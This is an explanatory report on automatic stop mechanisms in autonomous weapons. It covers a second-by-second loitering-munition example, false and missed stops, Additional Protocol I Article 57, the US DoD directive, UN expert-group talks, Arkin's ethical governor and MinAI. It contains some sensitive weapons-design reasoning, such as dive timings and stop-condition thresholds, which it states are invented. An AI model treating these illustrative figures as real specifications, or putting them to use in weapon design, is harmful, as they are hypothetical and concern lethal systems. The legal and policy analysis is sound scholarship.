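# Automatic stops in autonomous weapons: real-time monitoring, false stops and the cost of interrupting an engagement

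## What an automatic stop is and how it can go wrong

An automatic stop, or automatic disengagement, happens when an autonomous weapon breaks off or withholds an attack without a human command, because its own equipment has detected that the attack may no longer be lawful or within orders. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It may strike minutes after a commander activates it. In that time a bus may park beside the target, the target may drive out of the permitted area, or its crew may surrender. An operator with a working radio link might notice and call the attack off. If the link is down or no one is watching, the attack goes ahead unless the weapon breaks it off itself.

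An automatic stop can fail in two ways. It can interrupt an attack that was lawful and within orders, which wastes an opportunity and sometimes the weapon, or it can fail to stop an attack that should not have gone ahead. Designers can easily make either failure rare, but making both rare at once is difficult.

### Weapon, engagement, monitor

Official definitions of autonomous weapons largely agree but differ on which weapons they include. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the American armed forces, defines them as weapon systems that can choose and attack targets without further operator input once activated, even if the operator can override them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of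 war, describes weapons whose sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and which apply force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon by the ICRC's description, but the American directive excludes mines.

Diplomats have worked on their own definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The definition in the group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is not excluded just because a person set the target parameters beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026 that a weapon still counts if people fix only a class of targets and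 the system determines which objects within that class to attack. A missile that homes in on the one ship its operator picked does not count. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

In this report, an engagement is the sequence from selecting a particular target to applying force to it. The ICRC uses "engage" only for applying force, but this report uses the wider sense because a stop needs time to work. The monitor is the hardware and software that checks during an engagement whether the conditions for continuing still hold. Each must be a condition that a machine can check, such as "the target is inside the marked area". If one of these stop conditions fails, the monitor trips and the weapon stops.

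### Supervised weapons and weapons without a link

The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in service have human operators supervising them in real time, and that militaries generally aim these weapons at military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Typical examples are close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from missiles, and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles approaching a vehicle. Both allow the user to cancel or suspend an attack. Many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and most operate where there are no civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out.

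The war in Ukraine has weakened that pattern, mainly because of jamming. A drone that depends on a radio link fails when the enemy jams that link, so both sides have moved functions onto the drone itself. Ukrainian units have begun to use jam-resistant drones that carry out the last stage of an attack without human input, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Jam resistance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India (2026) points out, since an operator may still have chosen the target before the link failed. Either way, no one can call the drone back once the link is lost.

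A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that in a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays this account from New Scientist but qualifies it with "if true".

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage told The New York Times that the drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator and that an on-board Nvidia minicomputer was believed to choose the final target (reported in Meduza's *NYT*, 2026). The Insider reports that operators had directed the drone to that station, where it apparently picked out propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and blew up before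 reaching them. If the experts are right about the antenna, no one could have called off the attack after launch, and only an on-board monitor could have stopped it.

Governments still disagree on rules for such weapons. The expert group's final report, adopted in September 2026, kept a characterisation of the weapons but dropped its references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the treaty's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument, but News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) notes that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

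### Abort, automatic stop, deactivation

People use "stopping" an autonomous weapon for three different events, and a weapon may be capable of one without the others.

A human abort command lets an operator end an engagement when they see a reason to. The Department of Defense calls autonomous weapons that allow this "operator-supervised" and requires that the operator be able to step in before damage reaches an unacceptable level. The command depends on a working link to the weapon, an attentive operator and enough time to react.

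In an automatic stop, the monitor triggers the stop. The American directive contains a similar requirement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must either terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Under the second option, the weapon halts and a person decides whether it resumes. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can only terminate the engagement. In both cases, the rest of the system stays active. A drone that has broken off one attack may return to searching and select another target a minute later, if its permission state allows that. The permission state is the set of actions the weapon's software may take at a given moment without fresh human input.

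Deactivation shuts down the whole system or all of its power to attack. Either a person or the machine can trigger it. The directive calls for clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off, while the GGE on LAWS's draft lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation alongside timely deactivation. Deactivation therefore differs from an automatic stop in scope, whatever triggers it. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise a self-destruct timer on a drone that cannot break off a dive. A 30-minute timer would not protect a bus that arrives in minute 18.

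### An engagement second by second

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, searches for a target and then dives on it with a warhead. Suppose a commander authorises one to attack vehicle-mounted air-defence radars inside a marked area for 30 minutes, and the munition selects which vehicle to attack. It is an autonomous weapon under every definition above. The GGE on LAWS's draft recommends limits like the commander's, covering types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

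The timings below are illustrative and do not describe an actual product. They are based on a 20-second dive that starts 1,500 metres from the target and proceeds at 75 metres per second.

| Second | What the munition does | What could trip the monitor | What a stop looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Matches a vehicle to the radar profile and selects it | The vehicle stands outside the marked area, or too little of the 30 minutes remains | The munition withholds the attack and goes on searching |
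| 0–6 | Circles, tracks the vehicle, collects more images | The match weakens, or the track jumps to a different vehicle | It drops the target and goes on searching |
| 6–10 | Turns towards the vehicle | A bus pulls up alongside; the munition's own position becomes uncertain | It turns back to its circle |
| 10–27 | Dives | People walk into the blast area; the crew climb out with raised hands; the vehicle crosses the boundary | It pulls up, or steers for empty ground |
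| 27–30 | Covers the last 225 metres | Any of the same events | No stop can now prevent the strike |

Second 27 is the point of no return, the last moment when a stop can still prevent the effect on the target. It depends on how hard the munition can turn. A sideways acceleration of about 20 metres per second squared, or 2 g, shifts the point of impact by ½ × 20 × t² metres in t seconds, which is 90 metres if three seconds remain, 40 metres with two and 10 metres with one. If the people beside the radar need 90 metres of clearance, the munition has to start turning by second 27. If the monitor needs one second to recognise a bus, the bus has to appear by second 26 for the stop to work.

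Suppose the munition selects a vehicle at second 0, 15 seconds before its 30-minute permission expires. A monitor that only compares the clock with the deadline lets the engagement start and breaks it off at second 15, five seconds into the dive. A better monitor predicts that impact would come after the deadline and withholds the attack at second 0, when stopping has no downside.

What the munition does after a stop also depends on when the stop occurs. Early on, it can keep circling. Late in the dive, it may lack the height or power to climb away, and the least harmful choice may be to crash in an empty field with the warhead disarmed. The condition that the designers choose as the least harmful is called the safe state.

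### When an engagement ought to stop

Many of the things a monitor should guard against are violations of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Four of its rules matter most.

- Distinction: the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A television van with a dish on its roof is not a lawful target, however closely it resembles a radar.
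- Proportionality: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. One radar may justify some risk to a nearby shed and none of the likely deaths on a full bus.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack in some circumstances.
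- Protection of people out of the fight: no one may attack a combatant who is surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. The radar crew in the example gain this protection when they surrender, although the radar itself remains a military objective.

The example is an easy case by the standards of this law. The ICRC regards military radars as military objectives by nature, so a radar that was a lawful target at activation will very likely still be one half an hour later, although its surroundings can change. Using autonomous weapons lawfully against people is much harder, because a person's status can change within seconds and sensors may not register the difference. The ICRC describes one soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and another about to shoulder one, two movements that can look alike in sensor data. It doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons against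 people in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law.

The ICRC also insists that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful. On that view, a monitor checks measurable stand-ins that people chose beforehand, rather than applying the law itself. Those stand-ins can be wrong, so the monitor may stop a lawful attack or let an unlawful one continue.

Orders add conditions beyond those set by law. A radar 200 metres beyond the boundary may be a lawful target, but the commander did not authorise an attack on it, perhaps because friendly troops are there. An engagement should stop if it becomes unlawful or goes outside the commander's orders.

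### Four outcomes and two kinds of false positive

Setting what ought to happen against what the monitor does gives four possible outcomes.

| | The monitor trips in time | The monitor does not trip in time |
|---|---|---|
| **The engagement ought to stop** | Correct stop: a bus arrives at second 14 and the munition steers away | Missed stop: the bus arrives and the munition strikes |
| **The engagement is lawful and within orders** | False stop: the monitor registers a shadow as a person, and a real radar survives | Correct continuation: the munition destroys the radar |

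"In time" means before the point of no return. If a monitor detects the bus at second 28, the detection is correct but too late, so it still counts as a missed stop.

A monitor that tripped in every engagement would never miss a necessary stop, but the weapon would never hit a target. The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to an acceptable level while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. It states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A working monitor will therefore make some false stops, and their number depends on where its designers set the threshold.

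A missed stop is also easier to discover than a false one, because it can leave casualties and wreckage for investigators to examine. After a false stop, the drone may simply have kept circling, and if the radar has since moved, investigators may be unable to establish whether the attack would have been lawful.

The term "false positive" is confusing here because an autonomous weapon contains at least two detectors. The target recogniser detects radars, so its false positive is a wrong target, such as the television van. The monitor checks for reasons to stop, so its false positive is a needless stop. Once the recogniser has selected the van, the engagement should stop, so the result is a correct stop if the monitor trips and a missed stop if it doesn't. If the recogniser instead misses a real radar, no engagement begins and none of the four outcomes occurs.

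A weapon's false-positive rate of 2 per cent (an invented figure) is therefore almost useless on its own. It could be the share of harmless vehicles that the recogniser mistakes for radars, or the share of lawful attacks that the monitor breaks off. More caution lowers the first rate and raises the second, because the recogniser demands a closer match and the monitor stops attacks on weaker evidence.

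## Legal duties to call off an attack and official rules on stop mechanisms

The legal duty to call off an attack comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In 1977, pilots, gunners and forward observers were the ones who noticed such problems. With an autonomous weapon, only a sensor may detect them, which makes almost every phrase of the clause harder to apply.

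The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, so their duty rests on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC words the customary rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, a qualifier that the treaty clause does not include.

### Article 57(2)(b) phrase by phrase

The clause is in the passive voice and does not name who must act. The nearby Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that people who execute attacks must take precautions too. A bomber crew plainly executes an attack, but it is less clear who executes a 20-second dive that begins 18 minutes after a commander activated the munition. The ICRC says a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, so the duty stays with the commander and the operator, however little they can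 do by then. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS contains the same principle, that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines.

An attacker can satisfy the clause by cancelling the attack, which ends it, or by suspending it, which leaves open whether it will resume. A munition that returns to circling has suspended the attack, and one that disarms itself and crashes in a field has cancelled it.

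Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to stop on fewer grounds than a commander might want a monitor to check. A breach of orders is not one of them, so a strike on a genuine radar beyond the ordered boundary would not violate the article. Surrender is not one either, because a separate rule forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight. The ICRC warns that using a weapon that targets people but cannot recognise a clear surrender and hold its fire may, depending on the circumstances, amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that no one survives. It sees the danger as greatest with swarms, where many strikes on defenceless soldiers would be foreseeable.

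The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves open who must know. Suppose a bus pulls up beside the radar 14 seconds into the engagement. If the munition is sending video to an operator who is watching, the clause applies because the change is apparent to someone who can act. If the video arrives while the operator is busy with eleven other munitions, the clause probably still applies. The ICRC's standard is information from all sources reasonably available at the time, and a commander can hardly avoid that standard by leaving a screen unattended.

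If the munition has no link, its camera may register the bus, but no human knows about it. On a narrow reading, "apparent" means apparent to a person, so the duty to cancel never arises. On a wider reading, the attacker has whatever information its own sensors collect, and a party whose weapon can detect the bus must make the weapon act on that detection. The wording allows both readings, but the narrow one is awkward because the less a weapon reports back, the fewer duties its user has during the attack.

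The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the commander also had a remotely piloted drone with a working link, the rules may have required using that instead. The ICRC also holds that commanders must keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient on their own. By that standard, a list of stop conditions loaded before take-off would not be sufficient on its own either.

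"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. No one can feasibly cancel a strike even one second after the point of no return, although the commander may still have to explain the choice of weapon. Military considerations include the lawful attacks lost to false stops. To take invented figures, it would be hard to call a monitor practicable if it broke off half of all lawful attacks, but a commander would struggle to justify doing without one that broke off one in a hundred. The definition does not specify how to judge monitors with rates between these two.

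Under Article 57, a missed stop may be a violation, depending on what the people responsible knew and could have done, but a false stop is not in itself a breach because no rule of humanitarian law obliges anyone to complete an attack. The reasons for avoiding false stops are therefore military, and they matter legally only in interpreting the word "feasible".

### Whether a machine can help discharge the duty

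In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot meet the duty simply by relying on a monitor. It concluded in an October 2025 paper that having self-deactivation mechanisms, sensor-based fuses or features that engineers may develop later does not "in and of itself" satisfy the requirement to take all feasible precautions.

The paper does give such features some legal weight. When a commander chooses between autonomous weapons, the rules may require the one that allows quick intervention and deactivation. Between two otherwise equal munitions without a link, the same reasoning would favour the one with a working monitor.

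The ICRC also says that users should be able to monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It says a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup self-deactivation feature, so that it stops working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

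These devices have a long history in the law on mines and similar weapons. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires self-destruction and self-deactivation features on the few types of submunition it permits. Such rules deal with weapons that remain dangerous after their purpose has ended. A munition diving on a real radar is still serving its purpose, so a device that meets these rules need not react to the bus.

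Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, gives a different account of the law in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He examines a related duty in Article 57(2)(a)(i), to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He reads the ICRC as suggesting that operators must complete this verification before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, and nobody knows at activation which one that will be. On his account, the duty continues to apply until the weapon has identified the target.

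Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuation, which means fixing on one particular person or object. He then maps these elements onto humans and machines in two configurations modelled on real systems. In the radar example, the division might look like this:

- Information: intelligence staff study the area before launch, and the munition's camera supplies images during the flight.
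- Reliability: engineers test the target recogniser in advance, and the munition computes how closely this vehicle matches the profile.
- Legal character: people decide beforehand that vehicle-mounted air-defence radars are military objectives by nature.
- Individuation: the munition alone picks out the vehicle at the roadside.

The argument also affects proportionality. An attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only for a target that is a military objective, so the attacker has to verify the target first. Sari reasons that if verification is incomplete when the attacker activates the weapon, the proportionality assessment must be incomplete too.

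Verification concerns the choice of a target, whereas the duty to cancel covers what happens afterwards, from second 0 to second 27 in the example. If a machine may supply some of the facts that verify a target, there seems to be little reason to bar it from reporting that something has changed. That would justify using a monitor as a source of information, but it would not answer the ICRC's objection that a person must make the legal judgement. A munition cannot weigh the harm to a bus's passengers against the military value of destroying a radar. It can only apply a rule that someone wrote earlier, such as "no strike with a bus within 90 metres".

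The dispute is therefore about whether a judgement made in advance about a class of situations counts as a judgement about the situation that arises. Sari notes that researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treated this as unsettled in 2021. They left open how long an assessment stays valid after activation and whether someone must keep it current.

In practice the answer depends on where the weapon operates. If it operates over an empty desert for 30 minutes, a commander can foresee nearly everything that might happen, and the monitor has little left to detect. The commander cannot do this in a town, but the ICRC would not allow the weapon there anyway, because it wants a treaty that confines autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The ICRC has the stronger case on who bears the duty, but Sari has the stronger case on timing, because a check made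 before anyone knows the target cannot cover everything the law requires about that target.

### The American directive

American policy already requires weapons to stop themselves in some cases. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that cannot keep an engagement within the limits their commanders and operators intended "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

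It is one of the listed results that testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" in. The directive does not prescribe a monitor or explain how a weapon should detect that it has reached a limit.

This trigger differs from the one in Article 57(2)(b). A munition that drifts outside its area must stop or request operator input, even if its target is lawful. A bus beside the radar triggers this requirement only if the constraints cover it. The directive separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, so it relies on commanders to turn legal limits into constraints that the weapon can observe.

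For weapons that use AI, the directive adds five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", requires AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. It also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but doesn't specify whether a person or the software should do it. This ability would help with a munition that starts chasing tractors, but it applies less well to the bus case, because a munition that dives on a real radar is behaving as its designers intended. The duty to avoid unintended consequences applies better there, provided that someone has defined those consequences in a form the software can detect.

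The directive is an internal policy that the department can revise without asking Congress or other governments. The version described here dates from January 2023, and Sari's 2026 paper still cites it.

### The United Nations text on deactivation

The GGE on LAWS spent little of 2025 on stop mechanisms. According to SIPRI, it gave particular attention to two themes that year, the characterisation of the weapons and the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* that delegations at the September session discussed a revised characterisation on the Thursday and ICRC wording on the weapons' critical functions on the Friday.

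The December 2025 draft listed deactivation among several measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. States were to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" self-destruction or similar mechanisms. Either was enough, so a drone with a self-destruct timer and no means of recall would have met the recommendation. The draft did not mention breaking off a particular engagement.

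UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists several later versions of the text: a new draft of 5 June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. On 1 September the campaign group Human Rights Watch urged delegations to keep a paragraph whose components included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. In the same statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it also backed assurances that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

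Two days later the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the revision. According to a transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He sent the paragraphs on human judgement and control to informal talks that evening.

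The text was still unfinished on the afternoon of 4 September, and the chair proposed to "stop the clock", according to a United Nations transcript. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, design and development, ethical considerations, explainability and traceability. Deactivation is not on its list. Delegates at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, differed on how much practical detail remained. The chair said that the report specified how people exercise control and judgement, together with "relevant measures". Italy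 welcomed measures that put those concepts into practice. Panama regretted the lack of measures for applying them operationally, and France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters were among the missing elements. None of the four mentioned deactivation, so their statements do not establish whether the December recommendation survived, or in what words.

The group's report is not legally binding. The group adopted it as a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

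The treaty's members agreed the group's two-year mandate in November 2026. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. A News reports that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

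### States for and against binding rules

Binding rules have majority support, but the group works by consensus, so the majority cannot impose a treaty on the rest. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put support for a binding instrument at 98 states, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC points to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

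At the preparatory meeting, Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate, and Panama for a new protocol with specific prohibitions and regulations. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but is open to combining it with political commitments. France said the mandate could be for negotiations and offered to work towards whatever could win consensus. States disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law, including any for stop mechanisms, and the ICRC argues that a treaty could settle the matter.

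Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that humans must control the weapons but would let each state decide the forms and methods of control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harmful effects of using force. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

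The United States opposed a binding agreement in November, Yeni Şafak reports. In September its delegation had praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for states to share their practice voluntarily. India wanted to continue structured discussions and cautioned against stigmatising new technologies.

The case for relying on existing law is reasonable for the basic duty, since the duty to cancel an unlawful attack already applies whatever the weapon. The case is weaker for weapon design. Two governments can accept the duty in good faith and still disagree on whether a munition without a communications link needs a monitor, and the present rules do not settle the question.

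### No text sets an error rate

A binding treaty might not settle how well a stop must work. None of the texts sets an acceptable rate of false or missed stops for autonomous weapons.

| Text | Legal force | When a stop or deactivation is due | Standard of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | Binds parties to Additional Protocol I | The target proves not to be a military objective or to have special protection, or the expected civilian harm proves excessive | None in the clause; "everything feasible" in the customary rule |
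| ICRC paper on weapons that users cannot stop | Legal interpretation and recommendations | The weapon no longer serves the purpose of its launch | "Effective" self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup |
| Department of Defense directive | Binds the American armed forces | The weapon cannot keep the engagement within its constraints, or behaves in unintended ways | "Sufficient confidence" |
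| GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 | None | Not specified | "Timely" deactivation |

The directive comes closest to requiring a numerical standard. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but sets no thresholds itself. Treaty law has reliability figures for the self-destruction and self-deactivation of certain landmines, though these apply to mines left in the ground, not to attacks in progress. In case of doubt, humanitarian law presumes that a person or an ordinarily civilian object is civilian, but it does not specify what percentage of doubt triggers the presumption.

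This leaves designers wide discretion over how many missed and false stops to accept. If 20 of 1,000 engagements should be stopped, one monitor might miss 10 of them and make five false stops, while another might miss one and make 150 false stops. None of the four texts gives a figure that would rule out either monitor.

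## Turning legal rules into conditions a weapon can check

No one can set an error rate for a monitor until someone decides what it checks. Before launch, lawyers, commanders and engineers have to translate the law and the orders into conditions the monitor can check, and each translation leaves out part of the rule.

### Measurements, proxies and judgements

Some requirements concern area, time, number of attacks or accuracy of navigation, which the weapon can measure with its own instruments. Most of these requirements come from the commander's orders rather than from humanitarian law. The weapon compares the time with a deadline or its position with a boundary, and the result is correct as long as the instruments are accurate.

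Other requirements concern facts that no instrument measures directly, so designers choose proxies, which are features that usually accompany those facts. Target type, protective emblems, people near the target and signs of surrender all need proxies. One weapon that relies on them is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the shell's sensors search a radius of about 150 metres and that it attacks an object that meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. No operator confirms the choice. These criteria are sensible proxies for an armoured vehicle, but painting a red cross on an armoured ambulance changes none of them.

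Assessing military advantage and excessive harm requires judgement. An air-defence radar may matter enormously on the morning of an air raid and very little the next day, though it looks the same on both days. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes proportionality as weighing threats against the risks of countermeasures in their current context, usually with some form of human control. For these assessments, the munition can only apply a limit that people set beforehand.

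### Eight stop conditions for the radar example

The munition in the radar example might check the conditions below and stop if any failed. The numbers are invented.

| Condition for continuing | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted impact point is inside the marked area, with a margin for navigation error | Measurement | Friendly troops who entered the area after launch |
| Impact will come before minute 30 | Measurement | A ceasefire in minute 12 |
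| The munition has begun no more than three dives | Measurement | Whether another munition has already destroyed the radar |
| The estimated position error is below 15 metres | Measurement | False satellite signals that keep the estimate small while the true error grows |
| The vehicle's match with the radar profile stays above 0.9 | Proxy | A television van that scores 0.93 |
| The camera shows no bus, and no more than five people (the usual crew), within 90 metres | Proxy | People indoors or under trees; five civilians on foot |
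| The camera shows no red cross, red crescent or red crystal within 90 metres | Proxy | A dirty or folded emblem; a clinic that displays none |
| Nobody beside the vehicle has raised their hands or shows a white flag | Proxy | Crew members who are still inside, or wounded and unable to signal |

The condition about buses and people depends on its writer's unstated judgement that a bus within 90 metres always makes the attack unacceptable and a shed never does. The condition gives the same result whether the radar is idle or guiding missiles at an aircraft, although the military advantage of destroying the radar differs greatly between the two cases. It also has to allow attacks when the crew is present, because crew members are lawful targets until they surrender, and a ban on any person within 90 metres would stop nearly every attack on a manned radar.

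When the camera's view is poor, a small difference in how a condition is worded can decide whether the weapon stops. Suppose smoke covers half the circle and no bus is visible in the other half. The condition "the camera shows no bus" is met and the dive continues, but the condition "the camera has a clear view of the whole circle and shows no bus" is not met, so the munition turns away. The stricter wording protects people hidden by the smoke, but it also produces a false stop whenever the smoke hides no one.

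### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also tried to put the judgement of proportionality into software. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, his group built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works in five steps.

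1. People encode the rules in advance as prohibitions or obligations. Each rule has a logical formula, a plain-language description, a note of its origin and a switch that makes it active or inactive. Prohibitions from the law of war go into long-term memory, which nobody can change without "two-key permission". Rules of engagement for the particular mission go into short-term memory.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, map data and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes them whenever the control software proposes an attack.
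3. It tests the proposal against the prohibitions, and a single violation rules the attack out. It then looks for an obligation, because the attack may proceed only if at least one active rule requires it.
4. If either test fails, a component called the lethality permitter blocks the command to fire. The aircraft resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule caused the block.
5. If the attack passes both tests, a collateral damage estimator searches for the least harmful way to carry it out, and can still block it.

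If F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibited situations and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, step 3 allows an attack only when

¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

is true. Holding fire is therefore the default. The protection is weaker when information is missing, however. The governor will not attack a target it has not identified with enough certainty, but a hospital that appears neither on the map nor in the sensor data cannot make a prohibition true.

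The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. It adds up the expected structural damage and casualties for each position and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor suppresses the attack.

A table defines "too high" by limiting the expected collateral damage for each level of the target's military necessity, on a scale of 1 to 5. It permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The group described these values as purely hypothetical. People, not the software, judge what is excessive when they assign the necessity level and decide which harms count as low.

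### What the simulations showed, and what followed

The group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The aircraft's control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The mission had a necessity level of 2, so the prototype counted a possible death in the taxi as low collateral damage.

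The cemetery case shows how a formula can forbid more than the law it translates. The prohibition is described as a ban on attacking cultural property, but its formula forbids attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, including soldiers whom an attacker could lawfully strike without damaging a gravestone. Under the narrower description, the block may well have been a false stop.

The demonstrations showed that software can apply encoded rules to a proposed attack and explain the result, but they did not test whether a weapon could supply the facts those rules require. Arkin's group called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research, and the two published scenarios include no error rates. The governor also acted before the weapon left the aircraft. If a second taxi had arrived while the bomb was falling, nothing in the demonstration would have stopped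 the bomb. To serve as a monitor on the loitering munition, the governor would have to repeat its checks throughout the dive, when the only options left are to continue or steer away.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) described a companion prototype, a "responsibility advisor" for use before missions, and discussed the possible consequences of letting operators override the system. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, followed in September 2009. The science writer Paul Hyman later wrote that it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would use the design, and quoted Arkin as saying that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback". Arkin told another interviewer, Weng, that his group had developed a version for health-care robots.

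### MinAI, a narrower brake

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider Arkin's governor too ambitious. Reasoning about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, requires complex logic, which they argue is more likely to introduce fatal errors, especially where interests conflict. Their alternative, "minimally-just" AI or MinAI, checks only for things a weapon must not hit: protected symbols and locations, signs of surrender, and places where people are out of the fight. The constraints are hard-coded, and the weapon aborts an ordered strike if it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area. It also keeps a log for later review.

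In this scheme, people choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon can only veto their choice. The word "unexpectedly" matters because the planners may already have assessed what the weapon detects. If they have examined a red cross on a roof and concluded that it is fake, the weapon should not abort when it detects the same cross.

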